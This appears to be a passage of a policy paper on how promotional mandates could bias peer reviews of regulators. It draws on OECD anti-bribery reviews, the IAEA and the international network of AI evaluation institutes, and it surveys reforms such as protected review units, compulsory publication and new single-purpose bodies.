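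The OECD (2008) said the group was "disappointed and seriously concerned" by Britain's failure to reform its bribery laws. The group demanded written reports on new legislation for each of its quarterly meetings. It also warned that business partners and development banks might need to run extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. The group does not deserve all the credit, since the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, was already preparing a bill when the examiners visited.

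### Why the group could be so critical

The Anti-Bribery Convention gave the OECD Working Group on Bribery a right to examine Britain. Article 12 requires the parties to cooperate in systematic monitoring, and the OECD (2023) sets out the current procedure in a guide to the fourth round of reviews. A country helps set the date of the visit but does not have to request it, unlike the host of an IRRS mission.

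Article 5 also gave the examiners an unusually clear standard. It bars certain considerations from having any influence, so the examiners did not have to decide when influence becomes "undue". Ministers' references to aircraft orders and jobs were therefore relevant evidence as soon as the examiners found them.

France and Canada sent six examiners, including a police inspector, a vice-president of a Paris court and officials from the foreign, justice and finance ministries. Under the current guide, two countries each normally appoint two experts and should try to include a law enforcement official with experience of corruption cases. They choose these experts themselves and pay for their travel. The country under review has less influence over the team than the host of an IRRS mission does.

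The group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", which means everybody except the reviewed country has to agree. That country can have its opinions included, but it cannot use a veto to soften a finding. An ally could still hold out for gentler wording. The OECD publishes the report, and the country must publish a translation of the report's summary and recommendations within two months. By contrast, an Indian or Japanese minister could have kept an IRRS report private.

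The subject of the reviews matters as well as these rules. Bonucci and Maia Daniel (2026) argue in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* that foreign bribery is fundamentally a competition problem. If one country lets its exporters pay bribes, exporters elsewhere lose contracts, so other members have a commercial reason to want that country criticised. If BAE had lost its contract, an aircraft maker in another member country might have won it, so strictness towards Britain need not have reduced trade overall.

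The BAE case shows that an organisation with a duty to promote growth can reject an argument about exports and jobs, but the organisation might be less strict if an adverse finding threatened growth in most of its members at once. The IAEA is closer to that situation, because a finding that a regulator lacks independence could delay a reactor without helping another country to build one.

### Weaknesses of the bribery reviews

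The group can criticise a government much more easily than it can make the government act. Nearly nine years passed between its first warning about Britain's law and the 2008 report. According to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023), Chile had made no progress on 17 of 18 outstanding recommendations in March 2023. Two years later the group complained that Denmark had submitted neither of its follow-up reports on time, and judged a Polish reform plan insufficient. *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* describes political will as crucial, because states usually cannot be punished for ignoring peer reviews.

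The group can increase the pressure by demanding more frequent reports, writing to ministers, sending a high-level delegation or advising companies to take extra care when dealing with firms from the country. But the OECD acknowledged in its *5 key data insights* (2026) that significant gaps in enforcement remain.

The United States is a harder test for the group than Britain was. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery to further the country's "economic and national security". The next month, other parties raised concerns with the group about the order's possible effects, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. This response was milder than the press release that followed the BAE decision, although the order was only a month old and its consequences were still unclear. Bonucci and Maia Daniel observed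 that by August 2026 the United States had visibly reduced both its foreign bribery cases and its engagement with the group.

Bonucci's criticisms of the system are worth taking seriously because he was the OECD's legal director and took part in the 2008 review, so he has some reason to think well of it. He and Maia Daniel write that the group relies heavily on enforcement statistics from the governments it monitors, which are least reliable when a government has stopped enforcing the law. They also report tight budgets and a risk of retaliation against people who tell the group about failures. Under the current rules, officials of the reviewed country may attend meetings with companies and campaigners but not intervene, so some witnesses would presumably say less.

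### How a review of an AI institute might go

An AI review would start without the bribery group's legal authority. The AI Recommendation instructs the Digital Policy Committee to continue its work on AI and improve the measurements behind AI policies, write practical guidance, provide a forum for discussion, and report to the Council on how governments implement it. It does not instruct the committee to examine individual institutes or regulators. A government could probably still invite a review, since Article 3 of the OECD Convention allows members to take part in agreed studies and projects.

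A compulsory programme would be much harder to create. The Council normally needs the agreement of all members, so any member that is home to large AI companies could block the programme. A member may also abstain, which lets the others proceed but means the decision does not apply to that member. The countries whose institutes test the most advanced models could therefore stay outside the system by abstaining.

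If a government does invite the OECD to review its AI institute, the OECD's promotional mandate could first affect the scope of the review. The Recommendation covers research funding, skills, computing infrastructure and adoption as well as safety, so a team could spend most of its visit on whether the country is making good use of AI. The team might praise a new computing centre at length in its report and never ask why the institute had withheld the results of a test. To prevent this, the government would need to agree in advance that the review would cover the institute's dealings with developers and ministers.

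The OECD would have trouble finding reviewers who understand advanced models but have no stake in the companies that make them. Its expert network includes business representatives, who could explain the technology to a review team but should not join it. Officials from other institutes would be a better choice, though they may depend on the same companies for access to unreleased models. The bribery reviews have less of this problem, because police inspectors can learn to investigate bribery without permission from companies such as BAE.

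The standard applied would be the weakest part of an OECD review. The Recommendation does not require an AI institute or regulator to be independent of industry or of ministries that promote AI, but it does tell governments to encourage innovation when they revise their rules. A team that applied it faithfully could criticise an institute for slowing innovation but would have no clear basis for criticising its closeness to a developer. The OECD's guidance for economic regulators would help, particularly on funding and later employment. However, that guidance was written for bodies with legal powers over companies. An institute that depends on voluntary access needs additional rules, such as who can delay a test report and for how long.

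The OECD's own assessment of the Recommendation suggests how the findings might read. The committee that had proposed the text also reported on its first five years (OECD, 2024). It concluded that governments were implementing the text and that it remained "fully relevant", though it proposed revisions, including the stronger wording on safety. Nobody could use such a general conclusion to tell a captured institute from an independent one. A review would need findings on each institute and a rule, such as consensus minus one, to stop the host from removing those findings.

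Publication would depend on the terms of the invitation, and the existing timetable for follow-up is far too slow. The committee's next report on the Recommendation is due by 2029, five years after the last revision, and later reports are required only every ten years. The bribery group expects a written progress report within two years, but even that would be a long wait for an AI institute, which may test several generations of models in that time.

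## The international network of AI institutes as a reviewer of its members

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a forum in which ten public bodies compare ways of testing AI models. It has no published procedure for reviewing a member. Its members test advanced models themselves, so they could probably judge the quality of another institute's tests. They would be less convincing as judges of that institute's independence, because several work under ministers who want AI to spread and most need developers' cooperation to see a model before its release.

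### From safety to measurement

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were institutes and government offices from the European Commission and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The members said they wanted to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems.

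The mission statement also connects safety with the spread of AI. It presents cooperation as a way to address risks, "drive responsible innovation, and expand access to the benefits of AI worldwide". This is a much weaker commitment than the IAEA's duty to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy, because the members did not undertake to increase the use of AI and part of the passage is about sharing its benefits with poorer countries.

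The emphasis changed in December 2025, when the members met in San Diego and took "safety" out of the Network's name. The trade press reported the new name immediately, for example in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting. The UK government's press release about the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says that "boosting public trust in the technology is vital to AI adoption" and mentions new jobs and opportunities for business, but does not mention risk.

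The new name changed the Network's work less than the press release might suggest. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises what the members had agreed in San Diego. They agreed that testers should state their objectives, make their methods repeatable, report uncertainty and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand, all of which a safety institute would also want. They left open whether a test should start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some participants correctly pointed out that not every test measures risk, but one might have expected a group founded to study risk to settle the question sooner.

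The members met again in July 2026 in Seoul, alongside companies and civil society groups, as they completed their first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments, and that these evaluators "play a crucial role in promoting trusted adoption of AI". The guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), opens by saying that shared ways of understanding AI are needed "to build trust and support confident adoption".

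All ten founding members were still in the Network in July 2026. China and India are not members, although the members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February. Kenya is the only African member, as *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out in arguing for a dedicated institute on the continent.

### A forum without a staff

The mission statement, the nearest thing the Network has to a charter, lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Testing may include joint exercises, in which several institutes test the same model and compare results, and members may also share results from their domestic tests. The words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualify each of the four commitments, so a member can decline to take part without breaking a promise.

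The statement creates no secretariat or budget, and it gives no member the right to examine another. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 add only the coordinator. Britain's institute described its role as leading the work to turn shared lessons into detailed guidance during 2026. Organising reviews would be a very different task, though an institute that already arranges the meetings would be the obvious choice for it.

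One advantage of having no permanent staff is that the Network has no officials of its own who might gain from the growth of the technology, as the IAEA's might. But it also has nobody who can insist on a difficult question when the members would rather avoid it, so the members' own interests would carry over unchecked into a review.

### Two meanings of adoption

The Network's documents mention trust and adoption so often that a critic could accuse it of having a promotional mandate. Whether that accusation is fair depends on what the members mean by those terms.

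Wanting AI to be adopted can be a good reason to test it rigorously. NAAIMES gives the example of a company choosing software to screen job applicants, which needs to know how often the software rejects strong candidates and how often it lets weak ones through. NAAIMES says the right measure depends on which mistake matters more to the company. A test that overstated the software's performance would hurt the company, which might well find out. Most of the guidance takes a similar approach, and people who want AI to spread have good reason to support it.

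An institute or its minister may also treat wider adoption as a goal in itself. An accurate test result that puts people off using AI then works against that goal. The conflict is worst when the harm would fall on someone other than the user. A bank that uses a model to draft letters loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, so the bank has little reason to ask for a test of that danger. A serious accident would set adoption back, as accidents did for nuclear power, but an official may not expect to take the blame for one.

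The scope of the guidance could be read as a sign of the second meaning, but a body with no interest in adoption might well have started with the same scope. The guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of whether people can defeat a model's safeguards, how likely the model is to behave in certain ways, and whether it helps users with a task more than an internet search would. These bear more directly on misuse than most automated tests do. However, the members give a sensible reason for starting with automated tests: new evaluators are likely to begin with them, and they are easy to run at scale. The members say the other kinds may follow, and after the Seoul meeting they planned guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

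In a post for the Network about limited resources, summarised by the AI Security Institute, France's institute advises evaluators to establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step. A reviewer could ask an institute the same questions to help tell the two meanings apart. If no result would have led the institute to warn against releasing a model, its tests mostly serve to reassure people.

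British ministers have at least said that some results should stop a release. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Cabinet Office reported this in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release in which it also hoped AI would "drive good growth and reindustrialisation". Controlling risks and promoting growth are compatible aims, but they could conflict over a particular model. A published result that delayed a profitable product would be much better evidence than a speech.

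### What the members promote

The strongest promotional duties connected with the Network belong to its members, and the American institute is the clearest example. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that CAISI will "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and serve as the industry's main point of contact with the government. The statement also directs CAISI to represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

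Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. That is a fair description of the statement's tone, but the centre kept serious safety work. It was to test for risks to national security, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in the AI systems of America's adversaries. These tasks give it no reason to be lenient towards a Chinese model, so any leniency would be towards American ones.

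The centre brings these aims to the Network. It belongs to NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for US interests there. Governments usually pursue their own interests in international bodies, and it is helpful that this one says so openly. But an official with those instructions would be an awkward choice to judge whether a foreign regulator was independent of American companies.

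The centre has also moved closer to the White House. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that in late September 2026 President Trump ordered a replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence". He prefers "Super Intelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier, and that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

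ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and that director's predecessor lasted only days. It has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why. Critics told the news agency that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Neither group could point to a finding that had changed, and outsiders cannot check for one because the reports are unpublished.

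Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable instruction. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that does research "to enable advanced AI governance". It was still part of the department on 30 November 2026, when its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). A directorate has little formal independence because its staff answer to ministers, and these ministers want economic growth from AI. Japan's former nuclear regulator, NISA, was in a similar position, although the British institute, unlike NISA, licenses nothing.

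*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also criticizes the British institute. It reports that the institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, ending with its renaming from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, and that members of Parliament have questioned its independence. It also argues that the new name removed some of civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. Narrowing the scope is a different problem from promotion, since an institute could drop subjects such as discrimination because a government cares more about terrorism, rather than to help the industry.

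The EU's AI Office is unusual in the Network because it has legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, and can fine a developer that refuses. But under Article 1, the act is also meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The AI Office therefore has something like a dual mandate, with the power to enforce the safety half.

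Japan set up its institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI, the ministry that once housed NISA. The parallel with NISA is limited, because the institute makes no licensing decisions for the ministry to influence. A reviewer should still ask who in METI sees the test results before publication, and what they can do about them.

| Member | Parent body | Connection with promotion | Access to models |
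|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Must enhance American innovation and resist burdensome foreign rules | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers want growth from AI | Developers' goodwill |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | The AI Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI | The Commission can require it |
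| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under METI | Parent ministry promotes industry | No regulatory power to demand it |

### Seventeen days without new models

Until recently, Britain's institute was the best example of what voluntary access could achieve. *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) says that leading developers had trusted the institute enough to let it test models before release, to a degree that no other independent body had matched. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests found dozens of vulnerabilities, and stresses that the institute has no legal power to make a company share anything.

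The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American agencies to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British institute tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the reason given was that American systems should be secure before companies shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026) added in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the institute's access may have been uncertain even before the request became public.

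The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the news on 12 October, the same day the British government announced that its scientists were testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

The request does not look like promotion, since its stated purpose was security and a delay does nothing for sales. But it showed that one member's government can cut off another member's access to models. If the Network had asked British officials to review the American centre that November, they would have come from an institute that had regained its access only a month before, and they would almost certainly have had that in mind when writing their review. The IAEA's reviewers may hesitate to offend a colleague, but their own regulators don't usually need the host's permission to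 do their jobs.

Developers have similar leverage over most institutes because they can delay or refuse access to their next model. Britain's institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it might test. Such agreements can give testers knowledge they could not get otherwise. A reviewer would want to read the terms, particularly to see whether the company can delay or comment on a report.

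### If the Network reviewed the American centre

The American centre is a useful case because Congress has already asked why the centre stopped publishing its reports, which is the kind of question a review should answer. The present administration seems unlikely to invite foreign reviewers, but if it did, promotion and the dependence on access could affect the review at each of the five entry points.

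The scope of the review would probably cause the most trouble. A technical forum would be comfortable reviewing how the centre chooses its tests, writes its prompts and grades the answers, and the centre might do all of this very well. Reviewers could then write an admiring report without reading the centre's agreements with developers or asking who in the White House sees the results. They would also need the government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which the administration finalised in August 2026 but had not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out the next month.

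The reviewers would come from the other nine members. British officials have the most experience but depend on American goodwill. Officials from the EU's AI Office depend on it less, but they regulate American companies, and the American centre has instructions to resist burdensome foreign regulation, so Washington would surely object to them. Reviewers from Kenya or Australia might have less to lose, though perhaps also less practice with unreleased models. The network has no secretariat, so the coordinator, currently Britain, would presumably choose the reviewers.

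The standard for a review would be the Network's guidance, since the members have agreed on little else. The guidance explains how to choose, run and debug a test, but doesn't set a standard for the tester's independence. It also builds on a draft by NIST, the centre's parent body, so the Americans would be judged partly by their own rules. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the rules are public and technical, and other countries helped to write the guidance. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) states that Australia's institute contributed to the guidance.

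The guidance could still expose one way a captured tester might help a developer. It calls for capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows the full extent of what it can do. If a model completed 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks with an ordinary prompt and 60 per cent with a carefully designed one, an institute that reported only the first figure would be truthful but would badly understate the danger. Reviewers who know the guidance would ask how hard the institute had tried to draw out the model's abilities. They would also check whether it had picked a test so easy that every good model passes, which the guidance warns against.

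The wording of a finding would depend on whether the American centre had to agree to it. The Network has reached its technical conclusions by consensus, and if it did the same here, the centre could refuse to agree until the language was milder. The members have at least committed to headline findings that ordinary readers can follow, and a team that honoured this commitment would write something clearer than the IAEA's announcement about Jordan.

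Publication would be difficult because some information about tests should stay secret. Canada's institute argues in ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, another post in the Network's series, for as much openness as possible about tests, but would withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons and methods for defeating a model's safeguards. An institute could use the same argument to hide an embarrassing result, or the fact that a developer had asked for a delay. A reviewer would have to separate legitimate secrets from information like this, and the host institute would hold the secrets and have a motive to say that the two could not be separated. The Network also has no rule requiring anyone to return for a follow-up check.

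A review of the EU's AI Office could go wrong in the opposite direction. The American member would have a reason to be harsh, because its instructions class some foreign regulation as a burden to prevent. It might describe a strict regulator as unpredictable or unscientific, and call for closer cooperation with industry. The Office could get a poor report even if its staff were independent of every company in Europe. People usually suspect that a promotional duty makes reviewers too lenient with the regulator, but it makes them too severe when they favour their own country's companies and are reviewing a foreign regulator.

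### The case for letting institutes judge one another

The best argument for the Network is that its members could repeat one another's work. Unlike a nuclear review team, which relies mainly on documents and interviews, a team from another AI institute could run the same test on the same model and check whether it got the same result. Several institutes already use Inspect, Britain's open-source software for running tests, which would make this easier. The members also agree that tests should in principle be repeatable.

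Repeating a test would be a real improvement on the interviews in Japan and India, but it has limits. The reviewers would need the exact version of the model, and would have to ask the developer for it if the model was unreleased. A large difference between the results might also come from inexperience or a tight budget. The American centre, with $10 million a year, could fall short without anyone having pressured it. A repeated test can show that something is wrong, but someone would still have to investigate the cause.

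Unlike most outsiders, members also know how institutes negotiate access. An experienced official could say whether two weeks with a model is normal, whether developers usually see a draft report, and which demands a company will drop if the institute refuses. The host would then find it harder to present an unusual concession as routine.

But the same official may have accepted similar terms at home. A British reviewer who wrote that voluntary access compromises an institute's independence would also be criticizing the British institute. A ministry hoping to promote AI would be unlikely to welcome a finding that institutes should sit outside such ministries. Even honest reviewers could be influenced, because an arrangement they work under every day comes to seem normal. The nuclear reviewers who passed NISA in 2007 mostly came from separate safety authorities, and even they found its position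 acceptable. Few members of the Network are as independent of the arrangements they would be judging.

The members are also a small group with many ties. Britain helped several countries set up their institutes, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, and it now coordinates the Network. Britain would therefore face the same conflict as the IAEA's safety department, which reviews regulators it has helped to set up. Courtesy among colleagues would probably also be stronger, because only ten members would take turns reviewing each other.

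Published opinion on the Network has mostly concerned testing and standards. The Atlantic Council recommended that the institutes develop consistent ways to measure and report on models, and take their work to the international bodies that write technical standards. If they succeeded, any outside reviewer would find it easier to compare institutes.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is much more pessimistic. It claims that the Network "has frayed" since the United States withdrew from commitments to test models jointly, and that its coordinating function is "increasingly nominal". That judgement is too strong for the Network as a whole. The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and the members later finished their guidance in July 2026. But they have done best at writing down methods, which commits nobody to revealing anything. Joint testing means sharing results, and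 a review would mean sharing contracts and internal emails as well, so a member that is reluctant to test jointly is unlikely to agree to a review.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could be an "honest broker" in technical matters, partly because it does not belong to either of the AI superpowers. The argument has some merit, since no American or Chinese official sets the institute's priorities. But its dependence on American developers has been tested more publicly than any other member's. Their other proposals would complicate its position further, because they want it to help build a British AI-testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would require a wider mandate.

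Making an institute responsible for the growth of the testing industry would give it a promotional duty of its own. The duty would be unusual because companies that sell testing benefit when customers demand more of it, so promoting them could encourage stricter rules. But if developers pay for the tests, the companies may compete by being lenient, and the institute would have a reason not to expose them.

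## Ways to separate review from promotion

ICAO and the OECD have both carried out frank reviews despite their promotional duties, so abolishing the duty is only one possible reform. At least six designs could partly separate review from promotion. They protect reviews from promotional influence at different points, and governments would probably resist the most protective designs most strongly.

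### Deleting the promotional clause

The most direct reform would amend the IAEA's Statute to remove the duty to expand the use of atomic energy. Officials could then no longer defend a lenient finding as part of the Agency's mission. This would weaken the case for leniency at all five entry points, but all five would remain open because the same people would still set the scope, recruit the reviewers and receive the host's comments.

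The Agency might also keep promoting nuclear power even if the clause were removed. Hibbs points out that the Statute does not mention nuclear security, but the Agency took up that work because enough members wanted it. Members who want help with reactors could likewise keep paying for it. The FAA faced accusations of favouring Boeing long after it lost its promotional mission.

The main difficulty is political. Findlay warns against underestimating how hard it would be to agree on changes to the Statute. Members amended it in 1973, but that amendment gave more countries seats on the Board, whereas deleting the promotional clause would take away something many members value.

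### A protected review unit

The Agency could instead keep its promotional duty and move the IRRS programme into a separate unit. The Board would appoint the unit's head for a single fixed term and set its budget separately, and the unit would issue its reports and press releases without the Director General's approval. This would protect the choice of reviewers and the wording of findings, because the mission's coordinator would no longer work for managers who answer to the Director General.

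The Agency's weapons inspections show why the Director General's approval matters. When inspectors suspect that a country has broken its commitments, lawyers, inspection staff and members of the Director General's office draft the report together, and the Director General approves it. ElBaradei recalled that reports on Iran usually went through 10 to 15 drafts. According to Findlay, critics complained that the external relations office had too much influence and softened technical findings because of their likely political effects.

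Findlay doubts that the Agency could work any other way, because such reports have legal and political consequences that technical staff may not foresee. This defence is reasonable when a report could lead to sanctions or war, but much weaker for a report on a nuclear regulator, where the worst immediate consequence is usually political embarrassment for a minister. Findlay also recommends a standard template and agreed terms for reports on violations, and an IRRS unit could adopt both with little effort.

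The Agency already has an internal oversight office that evaluates its technical cooperation programme, which helps mostly poorer countries use nuclear technology. The office has been fairly critical, including of how poorly projects tracked their results. But by 2010 the Agency had fully carried out only 68 per cent of the 195 recommendations from 2002 to 2009 that it had accepted at least in part. So it seems a unit inside a promotional body can criticise promotional work, though this one was judging its own organisation rather than a government that might take offence.

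A protected review unit would need extra staff and would lose some contact with colleagues who know new reactor designs. Promotional interests could still influence a review, because the host would propose its scope and decide whether to publish it.

### A separate treaty with a borrowed secretariat

States that sign a treaty can review one another, with an existing organisation supplying only the staff who run the meetings. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and the OECD's bribery group both work this way, though the bribery group has much stronger procedures.

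This arrangement limits the influence of a promotional organisation's staff over the choice of reviewers and the wording of reviews. It does not restrain governments that want to promote the technology themselves, which may be why the Convention's parties have criticised each other so mildly.

The treaty's members also need to be the only ones who judge compliance with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons, created no organisation of its own and relied on the IAEA to check compliance. This gave a role to the IAEA's Board as well as its inspectors. Findlay finds it remarkable that countries outside the treaty, such as India, have therefore been able to judge whether others complied with it. The bodies for the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests do not have this problem, because all their members are parties to the treaty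 concerned. If governments attached an AI treaty to the OECD, they should use its offices and staff but not let its Council judge compliance.

Negotiating a treaty takes years, and the countries that most need a review can decline to sign. Borrowed staff would still depend on the host organisation for their next job.

### Reviewers chosen by someone else

A cheaper reform would change only who picks the review team. Other governments could choose the members, as they do for bribery reviews, or an official could draw names by lot from a list of qualified people. A panel that includes people from outside government could also make the choice.

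A panel that selects review teams could be modelled on the General Assembly of the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly produced timber. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the assembly's environmental, social and economic chambers, which have equal voting power. This structure would make it hard for a promotional department to fill a review team with sympathetic colleagues.

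In the timber scheme, a single accreditation body also oversees the more than 40 organisations that certify forests and companies. An accreditor for reviews of regulators could reopen a sample of old missions, such as the one to Japan in 2007, and check whether the evidence supported their verdicts.

Changing how reviewers are chosen removes only one of the ways promotion can influence a review. An excellent team can still be given a narrow scope. Drawing reviewers by lot might also produce a team without the right expertise, especially in AI, where few officials have tested unreleased models.

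### Compulsory publication and follow-up

The reviewing body could publish every report by a fixed date and send a second team whether or not the government asked for one. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, comes close to this, as do ICAO and the bribery group. Its assessors check whether a country achieves 11 defined outcomes, as well as whether it has the right laws. The FATF then puts countries with weak controls on a public "black" or "grey" list.

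Compulsory publication could make the bargaining over wording worse, because a government that cannot keep a report private has more reason to fight over its language while the team is still writing. Compulsory publication therefore works best alongside a rule that keeps the host government out of the final decision on the text.

The drawback is that fewer governments would agree to a review, and experience with nuclear power suggests they would be hard to compel. In the IAEA's early years, people expected it to inspect plants for safety as well as for weapons, but Hibbs reports that the agency abandoned the idea in the 1970s because no treaty obliged states to allow safety inspections. In 2012, Findlay listed compulsory reactor safety reviews among the reforms that political opposition would make unachievable.

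Hibbs lists some reasonable objections to binding standards and international regulatory powers. States may find a minimum standard harder to raise once it is legally binding, and an international body with regulatory powers could blur each government's responsibility for its own plants. Neither objection applies to publishing the report of a review that a government has already accepted. The IAEA could make publication within, say, 90 days a condition of every mission. That would probably not require changing the Statute, since no state would have to invite a team.

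### A new body with safety as its sole aim

A new organisation that only reviewed regulators would have no promotional duty to influence its reviews. Courtesy and the interests of member governments could still affect them. The organisation would also be expensive, because it would have to duplicate expertise that the IAEA already has.

The most common objection is that a body offering no benefits would attract no members, and its proponents usually cite the IAEA's origins. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would hold nuclear material and spread peaceful nuclear technology, with safeguards against military use. In the roundtable by Rentetzi and colleagues, one reviewer of Roehrlich's history recounts that developing countries saw safeguards inspections as discriminatory, while industrialised countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Technical help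 was the Agency's "selling point", and Roehrlich thinks it still needs such "tangible benefits" to keep states in the inspection system.

The budget supports this account. Hibbs describes an understanding between richer and poorer members that funding for inspections and technical help would grow together, which some participants regarded as a cynical compromise. Between 1970 and 1994, annual spending on inspections rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the fund for technical help rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. Hibbs also considers technical help the main reason the great majority of members belong.

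Historians disagree about how much the bargain explains. Kurosaki asks whether the Agency would have lost its importance if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. Roehrlich replies that this is "mostly an academic question", because the Statute contains both tasks. That is a fair reply from a historian of the IAEA, but anyone designing a new body has to address Kurosaki's question.

Findlay's account suggests that the original offer mattered less than is often assumed. The Agency never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower described, because countries preferred to deal directly with suppliers such as the United States. Yet 54 states attended its first General Conference in 1958, and it had 144 members by 2011. Either modest help was enough to attract them, or many joined for other reasons, such as wanting a voice in nuclear affairs.

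More importantly, the bargain was about weapons inspections. Higuchi notes that after the Chernobyl accident few members were willing to submit their nuclear power programmes to the Agency's review, although it had been promoting nuclear technology for almost 30 years. Benefits helped bring countries into the organisation and, later, into the inspection system, but they did not persuade many to accept safety reviews. The objection is therefore a better argument against a weapons inspection agency that offers no benefits than against a separate reviewer of regulators.

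A favourable review can also benefit a government. Hans Blix, when he led the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift would be less credible. By the same reasoning, a favourable report from a body with no interest in promotion should be worth more to a government than one from the IAEA, though this would appeal mainly to governments that expect to pass.

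### Proposals for an international AI body

Several people have proposed international bodies for AI, often with the IAEA in mind. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI and nuclear technology are too different for this comparison, but the proposals still show whether people designing a new body would repeat the IAEA's dual mandate.

Trager and colleagues propose the most detailed plan, an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the oversight of companies mainly to national regulators. Before certifying a country, it would check that the country had adopted the international standards and could reliably enforce them. Other countries could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling specialised chips to those countries. The organisation would therefore judge national regulators directly,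 and governments would have a strong commercial reason to let it.

Trade sanctions are a good answer to the worry about attracting members. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. But sanctions would put more pressure on the certification decision. Refusing to certify a large economy would hurt its trading partners too, and a rival might press for refusal to protect its own companies. The plan does recommend decision-making rules to stop governments from using the organisation for unrelated political ends.

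The plan leaves open whether the new organisation "or a separate organization" would share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. Giving this task to the new organisation would recreate the IAEA's problem in a milder form. If governments chose a separate organisation, a country could receive help from one body and be judged by another.

The plan also contains a conflict of interest unrelated to promotion. Countries that lack the means to regulate AI companies could ask the organisation to monitor those companies for them, and the plan suggests that certifying these countries might then be cheaper. Part of any saving would come from the organisation checking its own work. The plan gives certification and monitoring to different parts of the organisation, which helps, but the IAEA's separate departments show how far such a division can erode.

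*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar organisation that would set standards and help countries meet them. It cites the FATF and ICAO as examples of bodies that also monitor countries' regulation, so this organisation could judge national regulators too. It predicts that the help would give countries greater access to advanced AI. This is weaker than a duty to increase the use of AI, but officials who had helped a country qualify for access would be poor judges of whether it deserved to qualify.

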